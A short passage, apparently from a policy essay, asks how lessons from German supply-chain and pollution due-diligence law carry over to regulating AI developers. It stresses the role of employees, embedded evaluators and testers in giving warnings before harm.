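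The findings about what companies do internally probably carry over to AI developers better than the findings about harm. There is little reason to expect an AI developer to be slower than a German manufacturer to set up a committee and a complaints procedure when a law requires them. The pollution results carry over less well because factories could measure their releases and see the number fall, and cutting waste often saved them money. An AI developer gets no such feedback when it avoids a catastrophe, and it may lose its lead by being cautious.

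In Germany, outside complaints revealed most of the distant supply-chain violations. This is more worrying for AI, because a pandemic or a loss of control has no victims to complain beforehand, and an unreleased model has no customers. The warning would have to come from an employee, an embedded evaluator or a tester. A company-level law that did little to protect and inform those people would therefore lack the part that seems to have worked best in Germany.
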